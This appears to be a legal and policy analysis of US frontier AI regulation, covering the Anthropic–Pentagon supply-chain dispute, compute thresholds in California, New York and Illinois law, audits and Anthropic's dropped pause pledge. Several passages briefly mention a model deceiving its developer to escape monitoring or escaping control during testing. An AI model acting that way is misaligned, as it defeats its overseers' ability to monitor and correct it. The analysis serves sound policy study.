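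A developer can train a model and use it only inside the company, for example to write code or help build its successor. Purchasing clauses about delivered products don't apply to such a model, even if it helps someone steal the company's weights or breaks into another firm's network during a test. The government may still learn about the model if the developer volunteers the information. Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before offering it to anyone outside the company, but the court's account includes no mention of a contract term that required this.

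Even for models the government buys, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model only after training is over, before approving it for use. These tests can keep an unsafe model out of a military system, but they can't prevent harm during training, such as the theft of a half-finished model. A contract could set conditions for future training runs, though a developer could avoid them by not bidding.

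### Anthropic's refusal

A developer can reject the government's terms, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions if it wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

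On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he might designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in March. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026), the government had never before imposed that penalty on an American company.

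The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because other vendors accepted the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised concerns like Anthropic's, and OpenAI soon made a deal with the Pentagon. Refusing won Anthropic some customers. Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's US chart on 28 February, and some users deleted ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal. Anthropic's later revenue growth is weaker evidence that refusing did it little financial harm, because a court suspended the restrictions on 26 March.

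Two courts then reached different results under different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She declined to apply the test for contractors, which is more lenient toward the government, because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies went well beyond a customer's decision to stop buying. She also found that the statute gave Hegseth no power to order the boycott. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

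On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. It found that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act allowed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The majority held that the designation did not require bad faith by Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes its reasoning that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

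The courts also disagreed about the technical risk. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that any replacement must pass the Pentagon's tests. The D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. Lin's account of how the system works is more convincing. But the majority's concern about training doesn't depend on secret access, since a developer can build refusals into a model before delivering it.

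The D.C. Circuit majority cited the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as a reason to fear the model might not do what the Pentagon needs. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one of the main precautions a developer can take, and a federal buyer can now treat it as grounds for excluding the developer. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that this power could reach other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

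Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does much less to justify barring the first one from agencies with no military role or telling defence contractors to avoid it in their unrelated business.

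Neither of Anthropic's two limits was mainly about bioweapons or a model escaping control, so the dispute is only limited evidence about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 also has an exclusion for lawful federal activity, which makes a direct clash between that law and a Pentagon contract less likely. But an "any lawful use" clause makes no exception for safety limits, so a developer that wanted to keep a restriction to prevent a catastrophe would face the same demand.

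The law may still change, because Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that the company argued the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

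### Can contract terms become industry practice?

Supporters of procurement conditions can reply that counting contractors understates the conditions' effect. A company that builds a testing team or a secure data centre for one large customer may find it cheaper to use the same one for all its customers. Contract terms can also apply to a contractor's suppliers, so a developer that sells only to a cloud provider may still have to meet them.

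Federal cybersecurity rules support part of this reply. Since the end of 2017, defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet a federal security standard. They must report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass the same duties on to subcontractors that handle the information. The standard therefore covers many small firms that never deal with the Pentagon directly. For years, however, the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they complied. In November 2025 it began phasing in a certification scheme that requires outside assessments for some of them.

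The cybersecurity rules also tend to stop short of a contractor's whole network, because they cover the systems that hold the military's information and the contractor can keep those separate. AI developers can similarly offer the government a separate model, as Anthropic did. A safety term would spread further if it applied to something the developer can't easily split, such as the security of the building where it trains all its models.

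Government purchasing conditions may or may not make wider practice safer, depending on what the buyer asks for. After the February order, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Federal buying power affected business well beyond the Pentagon's own contracts and made a developer's safety limits look like a commercial risk.

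## Which dangerous models fall below a training-compute threshold?

A statute can apply to developers that refuse the government's terms or never bid for its contracts, but it has to define which developers it covers. California, New York and Illinois all start with training compute. This criterion looks content-neutral because a developer passes 10^26 operations by running many chips for weeks or months, regardless of what its models output.

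*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, lists practical advantages of these thresholds too. Nobody can train a model without compute. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and officials can check it afterwards. Small firms and academics also stay outside the law's scope because they can't afford enough compute to reach the threshold.

But a content-neutral trigger doesn't make the rest of a law content-neutral. A ban on discussing virology would still be content-based if it applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Judges can also be suspicious of a trigger that affects only a few large speakers. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Only a few large papers paid the tax, because it exempted the first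 $100,000 of these supplies each year.

Compute is to a language model roughly what paper and ink are to a newspaper. Minnesota had no special reason to single out newspapers when it taxed paper and ink, but a state worried about catastrophe has a reason to single out powerful models, so the comparison shouldn't worry a legislature too much. The state would still have to show that its threshold tracks the danger reasonably well. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no machine-learning research shows that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause catastrophes. Most supporters defended the number as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4. A threshold that misses many dangerous models is therefore somewhat harder to defend in court.

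### The tests in each law

| Law | Models covered | Size test for the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates |
| New York RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million in compute, and models distilled from them for over $5 million | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models in total |
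| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations, which the act presumes to pose systemic risk | None |

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* sets out New York's original tests. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced them with California's. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* still describes the old version as the law, including a clause on distilled models that the amended text omits. Latham & Watkins describes the definitions Illinois enacted as materially identical to California's and New York's.

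The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also counts the compute used to modify a model after its main training run, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. A developer therefore can't stop its main training run at 9 × 10^25 operations, add 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning and stay below the threshold. This rule has become more useful as developers have moved more of their training to the later stages. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that those stages had grown from around 1 percent of a model's training compute to somewhere between 10 and 20 percent.

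Many of the rules for counting training compute are still unsettled. Training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether the repeated work counts. It also doesn't mention the computing used to generate artificial training data, which the EU counts. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) argues that the law's effect depends on how officials define terms such as "frontier model". If officials in California and New York interpret the same words differently, a model could be covered in only one of the two states.

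Because of the revenue test, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations without becoming a large frontier developer. Under SB 53 it would still have to publish a basic report on each model it released and report critical safety incidents. But the act's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers, as does New York's main penalty.

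This gap may shrink as AI companies earn more. Kudon, a commentator quoted in Capitol News Illinois' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, said that $500 million in revenue is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. But the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so even a company with rapidly growing sales can stay below the threshold for many months.

### How fast a capability slips under the line

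Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes C operations now will take C / r^t after t years.

If training a model that can give expert help with a weapon takes 10^26 operations today, and that requirement falls threefold a year, a developer will need about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. If it falls sixfold a year, the figures are about 1.7 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^24. The requirement drops below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

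A capability that first appears well above the threshold takes longer to fall below it. If the first model to have it needed 5 × 10^26 operations, later developers could reproduce it with fewer than 10^26 after about 18 months if the compute required falls threefold each year, or about 11 months if it falls sixfold.

Neither rate is well established. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months (95 percent interval: 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold fall each year (range: 1.8 to 5.3). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, put the rate higher in December 2025, again with wide uncertainty. At the slow end of the 2024 range, the requirement after two years would be 3 × 10^25 operations, about eleven times what the sixfold rate implies. The 2024 estimate is also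 based on how well models predict text, which may be a poor guide to how well they help with a cyberattack.

Meanwhile, more models will exceed the threshold as developers use more compute. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, and analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The gap below the threshold is growing too, because developers who stay under it will be able to match the capabilities of older models, though the best models will remain above it.

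How much this matters depends on whether a capability becomes less dangerous as defences improve. That may happen with some risks, such as cyberattacks on systems that defenders protect with their own AI. Help with a pathogen seems more likely to stay dangerous. If a model can give a novice what he needs in 2026, an equally capable model will probably still do so in 2028, unless governments have strengthened their pandemic defences by then.

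### Distillation and borrowed models

Distillation lets a developer get some of a large model's abilities without paying for its training, by training a smaller model on the large model's outputs. Under SB 53, only the operations used to train the smaller model clearly count toward the threshold. The EU's broader count would also include the compute used to generate those outputs for training, but not the far larger amount used to train the original model.

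New York's legislature addressed this in its 2025 bill, which covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the final law leaves distilled models out. The clause depended on how a model was trained and how much the compute cost, not on what the model said, so removing it narrowed the law and did almost nothing to help the state in a free-speech case. The stated reason for removing it was to align with California. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that an Arizona bill, HB 4098, uses the same distillation test.

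Distilled models are usually weaker than the originals, and the original's developer already has safety duties, but those duties apply to that developer's own models. If an outside company collects the original model's outputs and uses them to train a model without safeguards, the first developer's framework doesn't govern the new model.

A company can also start from somebody else's finished model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power on it. Suppose a start-up modifies a public model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, using another 10^24. The modified model is above the threshold, but the start-up has used only 1 percent of the required compute, so it is probably not a frontier developer. A lawyer for the state could argue that the original run should count too, since the definition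 of a frontier model includes the compute behind a "preceding foundation model". California's vetoed SB 1047 was clearer on this point. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* explains that the bill treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

### More computation when the model is used

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It performs better on many tasks with more computing time per question, but this computing, called inference compute, does not count toward its training total. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Nobody outside the company knows whether o1 did.

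*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that requires 10^26 training operations in a model that answers straight away but might need only 10^24 in one that can reason at length or try many times. These figures are illustrative. Extra inference has helped most in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a system can often check its attempts. It is therefore a bigger worry for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, where a model may lack practical knowledge that more reasoning won't supply.

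Software around a model can also add to its abilities. A developer might give a small model tools, memory and internet access, or run dozens of copies in parallel on separate parts of a job. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a group is safer than one large model just because the small model took less compute to train. The state laws measure training compute separately for each model, so the group could fall outside them.

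Lawmakers could also count inference compute, but the total would be hard to interpret, because a harmless chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can use more compute in a year than its training did. A limit on the compute spent on a single task would track danger more closely, but officials would need much more information about how customers use a model than they need about a training run.

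### Where published estimates put real models

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders usually estimate it. A common method is to multiply the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In the table, the Llama figure comes from Meta, and the Grok 4 and GPT-4 figures come from Epoch AI.

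| Model | Training compute | Share of the 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | About 500% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | About 2 × 10^25 | About 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About 3.3 × 10^24 | About 3% |

DeepSeek then trained V3 further to make R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Even if the extra training had doubled the total compute, R1 would have reached less than 7 percent of the threshold. So R1 would have remained uncovered even under a law that counts later training, as SB 53 does.

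A model below the threshold is a coverage gap only if it is dangerous, and there is little evidence that R1 could have contributed to a catastrophe on SB 53's scale. But R1 does show that a developer can nearly match the best performance of a few months earlier using far fewer than 10^26 training operations.

A search turned up no published compute estimates for the leading models of 2026, so nobody outside the laboratories can say with confidence whether those models fall above or below the threshold. SB 53 doesn't help much, because the report it requires for a new frontier model must list the release date, languages and intended uses, but not the training compute. New York will publish the names of large frontier developers that have filed with the state, so outsiders will at least be able to see which developers are missing from the list.

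### Specialised biological models

Some models learn from protein or genome sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict how a protein folds or to design a new one, and the worry is that a skilled attacker could use a similar model to make a pathogen more dangerous. These models can be far smaller than chatbots. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 training operations, by the company's own figure. Evo 2, a genome model from the non-profit Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA. That gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each unit of training data.

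These models used 1 to 2 percent of the training compute in the state threshold, but lowering the threshold wouldn't be enough to cover them. SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which it defines as trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only designs proteins probably doesn't meet that definition, however much compute it uses. The New York and Illinois laws have the same wording.

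Federal rules have set lower compute thresholds for biological models than for other AI systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe, a Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese technology still prohibits certain deals involving such models above 10^24 operations, compared with 10^25 for other AI systems. ESM3 and Evo 2 exceed both biological thresholds, but the Treasury rule restricts investors and imposes no safety duties on American developers.

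A state could copy the lower biological threshold, but this would somewhat weaken its defence against a free-speech challenge. A developer would argue that the rule is content-based because it singles out biology. The state could answer that it regulates a type of training data because of what the resulting tool can do, and that a string of DNA letters is closer to a design for a physical object than to an opinion. The state's argument seems stronger for a model that outputs sequences than for one that explains virology in English. It would be stronger still if the law required developers to secure the model against theft, because that duty doesn't restrict what anyone may publish or ask.

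### Repairing the trigger

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that they are crude. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and called its threshold "an acceptable starting point", but conceded that some powerful models might fall outside it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* proposes using the threshold as a filter, with models that cross it examined more closely to decide whether they need further rules. The EU similarly lets developers argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk. Filtering keeps a low threshold from burdening harmless models, and the threshold itself stays content-neutral. But it misses dangerous models below the threshold, and the closer examination may have to consider what a model says.

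California's Department of Technology must also recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It can't change them itself, so changing the threshold would take a new law. If the legislature acted on the first review during 2027 and the change took effect in January 2028, two years would have passed since SB 53 came into force. At the rates above, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when the law came into force would by then need between 2.8 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25.

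The review may even move the threshold in the wrong direction. SB 53 requires the department to make the definition apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which favours a higher threshold as leading models grow. Raising it would exempt developers who have fallen behind, but also models with capabilities that were alarming when they first appeared. The legislature would instead need to ask how little compute now suffices for a dangerous capability. Changing the number for that reason wouldn't weaken the law's defence against a free-speech challenge.

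New York's new AI office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and may add reporting requirements. But the 10^26 figure is in the statute's definitions, so the office probably can't lower it. Starting in January 2028, the office must report on possible updates. An engrossed version of the Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets January 2029 for that state's first report.

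Designating individual models is quicker than waiting for legislators to act. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities present systemic risks. A state agency with this power could respond to an efficient new model, a distilled copy or a small reasoning system as soon as it appeared. If the power extended beyond general-purpose models, it could also cover biological tools.

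Letting officials designate models for their dangerous capabilities fits the problem better than any other repair, but it also weakens the law's defence against a free-speech challenge the most. An official who designates a model because it explains how to grow a virus is acting on the content of its output. Courts also distrust laws that let officials choose among speakers without clear standards. Neutral criteria, such as the number of users or scores on broad tests of ability, would reduce the legal risk but catch fewer models with narrow dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that triggers based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring the developer under the law.

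Dean Ball, who wrote the paper before joining the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, propose regulating the developer. Their law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It could then address all of the company's risky activities, regardless of whether o1-mini passed 10^26 or whether a change to a system produced a "new" model. It would also cover a laboratory with large investments and no sales. The law could also address dangers that come from no single model, such as the theft of a secret training method.

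Most of SB 53's duties concern frontier models, but its protection for employees who report dangers also covers a frontier developer's other foundation models. An employee who warns the attorney general about a catastrophic risk from a smaller foundation model is protected if the company has also trained a frontier model and the employee's job includes managing such risks.

A company might try to split its spending between subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long experience of treating connected companies as one. The speech risk is moderate. A spending test, like a compute test, doesn't depend on content, but a $1 billion threshold in effect singles out a few companies, which makes it more like the newspaper tax. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to apply strict scrutiny to rules for cable operators alone, because the operators' control over what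 reached viewers' homes justified treating them differently. A legislature that wants a spending test should therefore state on the record why the biggest spenders create distinct risks, for instance because they are the first to develop new capabilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention triggers that combine spending with compute, covering any developer that exceeds either threshold. This would protect against mistakes in one measure, but a company that spent $50 million distilling a dangerous model would fall below both thresholds, as would a small laboratory training a model on viral genomes. They concede that they have no very good way to regulate dangerous capabilities if these spread widely behind the frontier, and they recommend heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

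## What do process and security duties achieve without an outcome standard?

California, New York and Illinois require almost the same procedures of developers that pass the compute and revenue tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template that began with California's SB 53. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the template as the basis for a de facto national standard, so a weakness in it could affect most of the country.

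A large developer's main duty is to write a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. These include how it decides that a model is dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only in-house. The developer must publish the framework, follow it and review it every year.

| Duty | What the laws require | Who judges adequacy, and against what |
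|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All three states; Illinois from 2028 | The developer decides what to promise; the attorney general can sue if it breaks its promises |
| Security for weights | The framework must describe the developer's practices | The developer, against its own description |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The attorney general and the courts, against definitions in the statute |
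| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois; no such section in New York's act | The courts, against the statute |
| Outside audit | Illinois only, every year from 2028 | A private auditor, mainly against the developer's framework |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, in New York and Illinois | The courts, according to severity |

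Incident reporting has the firmest standard because the statutes define what counts as an incident, but the definitions are narrow. Under SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident until someone was hurt. New York and Illinois use the same definition. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

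SB 53's whistleblower rules cover more dangers than the framework does. An employee who manages these risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the company has broken no rule. If the company then punishes the employee, it has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the report. But the attorney general can seek penalties only for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework. If an employee correctly warns the state about a danger that the framework allows, the state has no remedy under this act.

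The penalties are small for the companies concerned. Anthropic's annual revenue run-rate had passed $30 billion by April 2026, and a company earning at that rate takes in $1 million in under 18 minutes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a registration rule that bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. None of the three laws expressly lets an official order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model.

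### Could a developer promise to do almost nothing?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 would be a poor federal standard because it never requires a company's commitments to be adequate. A company could in effect write that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" and still comply. It could later drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group adds that a developer who finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under SB 53 to reduce that risk.

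A developer that published a framework saying it would take no precautions would probably violate SB 53. The law defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and it penalises a developer that fails to publish a compliant document. The attorney general could argue that a document with no precautions isn't a framework at all.

A developer with good lawyers would instead cover all ten topics and set its danger thresholds very high. For example, it could promise extra safeguards only once a model has guided several novices through the whole production of a pathogen. It could then release a model that gives trained biologists a great deal of help without breaking any of its promises. New York's version requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, so a court there could demand a fuller description but not a lower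 threshold.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements, so the attorney general can sue a developer that tells the public its model cannot help make a nerve agent when its own tests show that it can. But a developer that truthfully admits to taking few precautions does not violate the ban. The ban also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

The group's point about known risks needs a small correction, because most frameworks will include a promise to respond in some way when a model crosses a danger threshold, and a developer that ignores its own promise breaks the law. Without such a promise, the statute imposes no duty to act. California's legislature wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but only in the findings at the start of the act, which are not binding. New York copied those words into its own findings.

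A federal contract can also weaken the framework. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with such a contract, so if the Pentagon insists on being able to use a model for any lawful purpose, the developer may be free to ignore a restriction it had promised California it would follow.

The group held up the RAISE Act as a better model because the version New York's legislature had passed required reasonable safeguards and banned unreasonably risky releases. The amendments removed both rules. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the amendments followed pressure from the technology industry.

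### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

Anthropic has set out its safety commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. In earlier versions, it promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

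SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force at the time, and it may not have covered Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The statute requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the law, not its other safety policies. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53, and the announcement, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

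If the pledge had been in the statutory framework, Anthropic would have had to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of changing the pledge. Nobody decides whether the justification is good. The act also leaves it unclear which version binds a developer during those 30 days, when the published framework may be out of date.

Anthropic could have faced a penalty if it had kept training in breach of the pledge before changing the policy, or if it had kept telling the public that it would pause. Otherwise, SB 53 would not have prevented or penalised the change. The New York and Illinois acts have the same rule on modifications. An Illinois auditor could check that the company published its justification on time, but the statute doesn't require the auditor to assess whether dropping the pledge was wise.

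Even the release ban that New York abandoned would have replaced only part of Anthropic's pledge, because it applied to deploying a model and Anthropic had promised to stop developing one. A model can do damage before release if someone steals it or it escapes control during testing.

If a law made every safety promise permanent, developers would promise less. SB 53 already has some of this effect, because a developer with a detailed framework has more commitments it could break than one with a vague framework. A minimum standard for everyone would reduce the advantage of being vague. It would also weaken the competitive argument for dropping a pledge, since rivals would have to meet the same standard.

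Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something like this four months after the policy change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes his June essay, which proposes rules modeled on aviation regulation. He wants qualified outsiders to test large models for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, and the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail.

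### What would an auditor check?

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two laws. Even with the requirement, the bill had broad support, with votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly protects the auditor's independence. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

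The auditor must decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act that contains the framework duty. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to asking each new model 50 questions about biological weapons before release. The auditor can check whether the developer asked all 50 and recorded the answers honestly. If the questions were too easy to reveal anything, the developer has still complied. The auditor's report must also assess the developer's internal controls, which gives a determined auditor some room for criticism, but the act sets no minimum for those controls. The act also requires "generally accepted auditing standards", but these govern how the auditor works and don't specify how safe the model must be.

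Illinois therefore addresses the complaint that nobody verifies a developer's promises, but not that the promises may be inadequate. An Illinois AI auditor will mostly check a developer against the developer's own rules, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules set by others.

California considered outside standards and then dropped them. The June 2026 draft of SB 813, which the committee analysed, would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards. Under the advanced standards, an auditor would have assessed whether a system's level of risk was appropriate to its likely uses and misuses. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the signed text omits the commission and both sets of standards. Instead, the state will decide by January 2028 how to recognise qualified auditors, and the law expressly doesn't require any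 developer to hire one. A completed audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit, which gives developers some reason to pay for one.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors through what CIO Dive describes as a state registry with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. An early draft covered only audits that another state statute required, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. SB 53 requires no audits, so that draft would have covered no frontier audits.

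| Law or proposal | Must developers have an audit? | What the auditor compares the developer with |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No, but the framework must describe any use of outside assessors | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | The act's procedures and the developer's own framework |
| SB 813, June 2026 draft | No | State standards for compliance and safety |
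| SB 813 and AB 1405 as signed | No | Requirements of other state laws, using the auditor's own methods |
| Amodei's proposal | Yes, above a compute threshold | Safety standards that could block a release |

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that SB 1119, the state's law on children's companion chatbots, includes independent child safety audits. California won't require companies training the most powerful models to get an outside audit for catastrophic risk.

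### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

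The accord extends the idea of outside audits to companies that California and New York don't require to have them, and does so before 2028. But a signatory can stop complying without publishing a justification, whereas SB 53 requires a company to publish one when it changes its framework.

State law might make a few of the promises enforceable indirectly. If a large developer falsely told the public that an independent auditor was checking its management of catastrophic risk, California could sue over the statement, but it couldn't make the company hire an auditor.

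A similar programme in the chemical industry had discouraging results. American chemical companies launched Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, committing themselves to codes of safety and environmental practice. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members' environmental performance improved more slowly than that of other chemical companies. The programme had no outside verification and no real penalties at the time. AI developers may be easier to shame into compliance because they are far fewer and more closely watched, but shame is a weak substitute for a penalty.

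### Process rules in other hazardous industries

Supporters of process duties can reply that nobody yet knows how to write an outcome standard. No test can measure whether a model has a 0.1 percent chance of contributing to a pandemic. Developers understand their own models better than officials do, and a requirement based on this year's tests could be useless next year. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024, in a passage the California committee quotes. It expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought the right standards would have to come from trial and error.

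Scholars call this approach management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that it suits industries where companies differ widely and officials have trouble measuring results. Frontier AI fits both conditions. SB 53 also lets better standards enter later, because a framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. However, the developer can still choose to incorporate very little.

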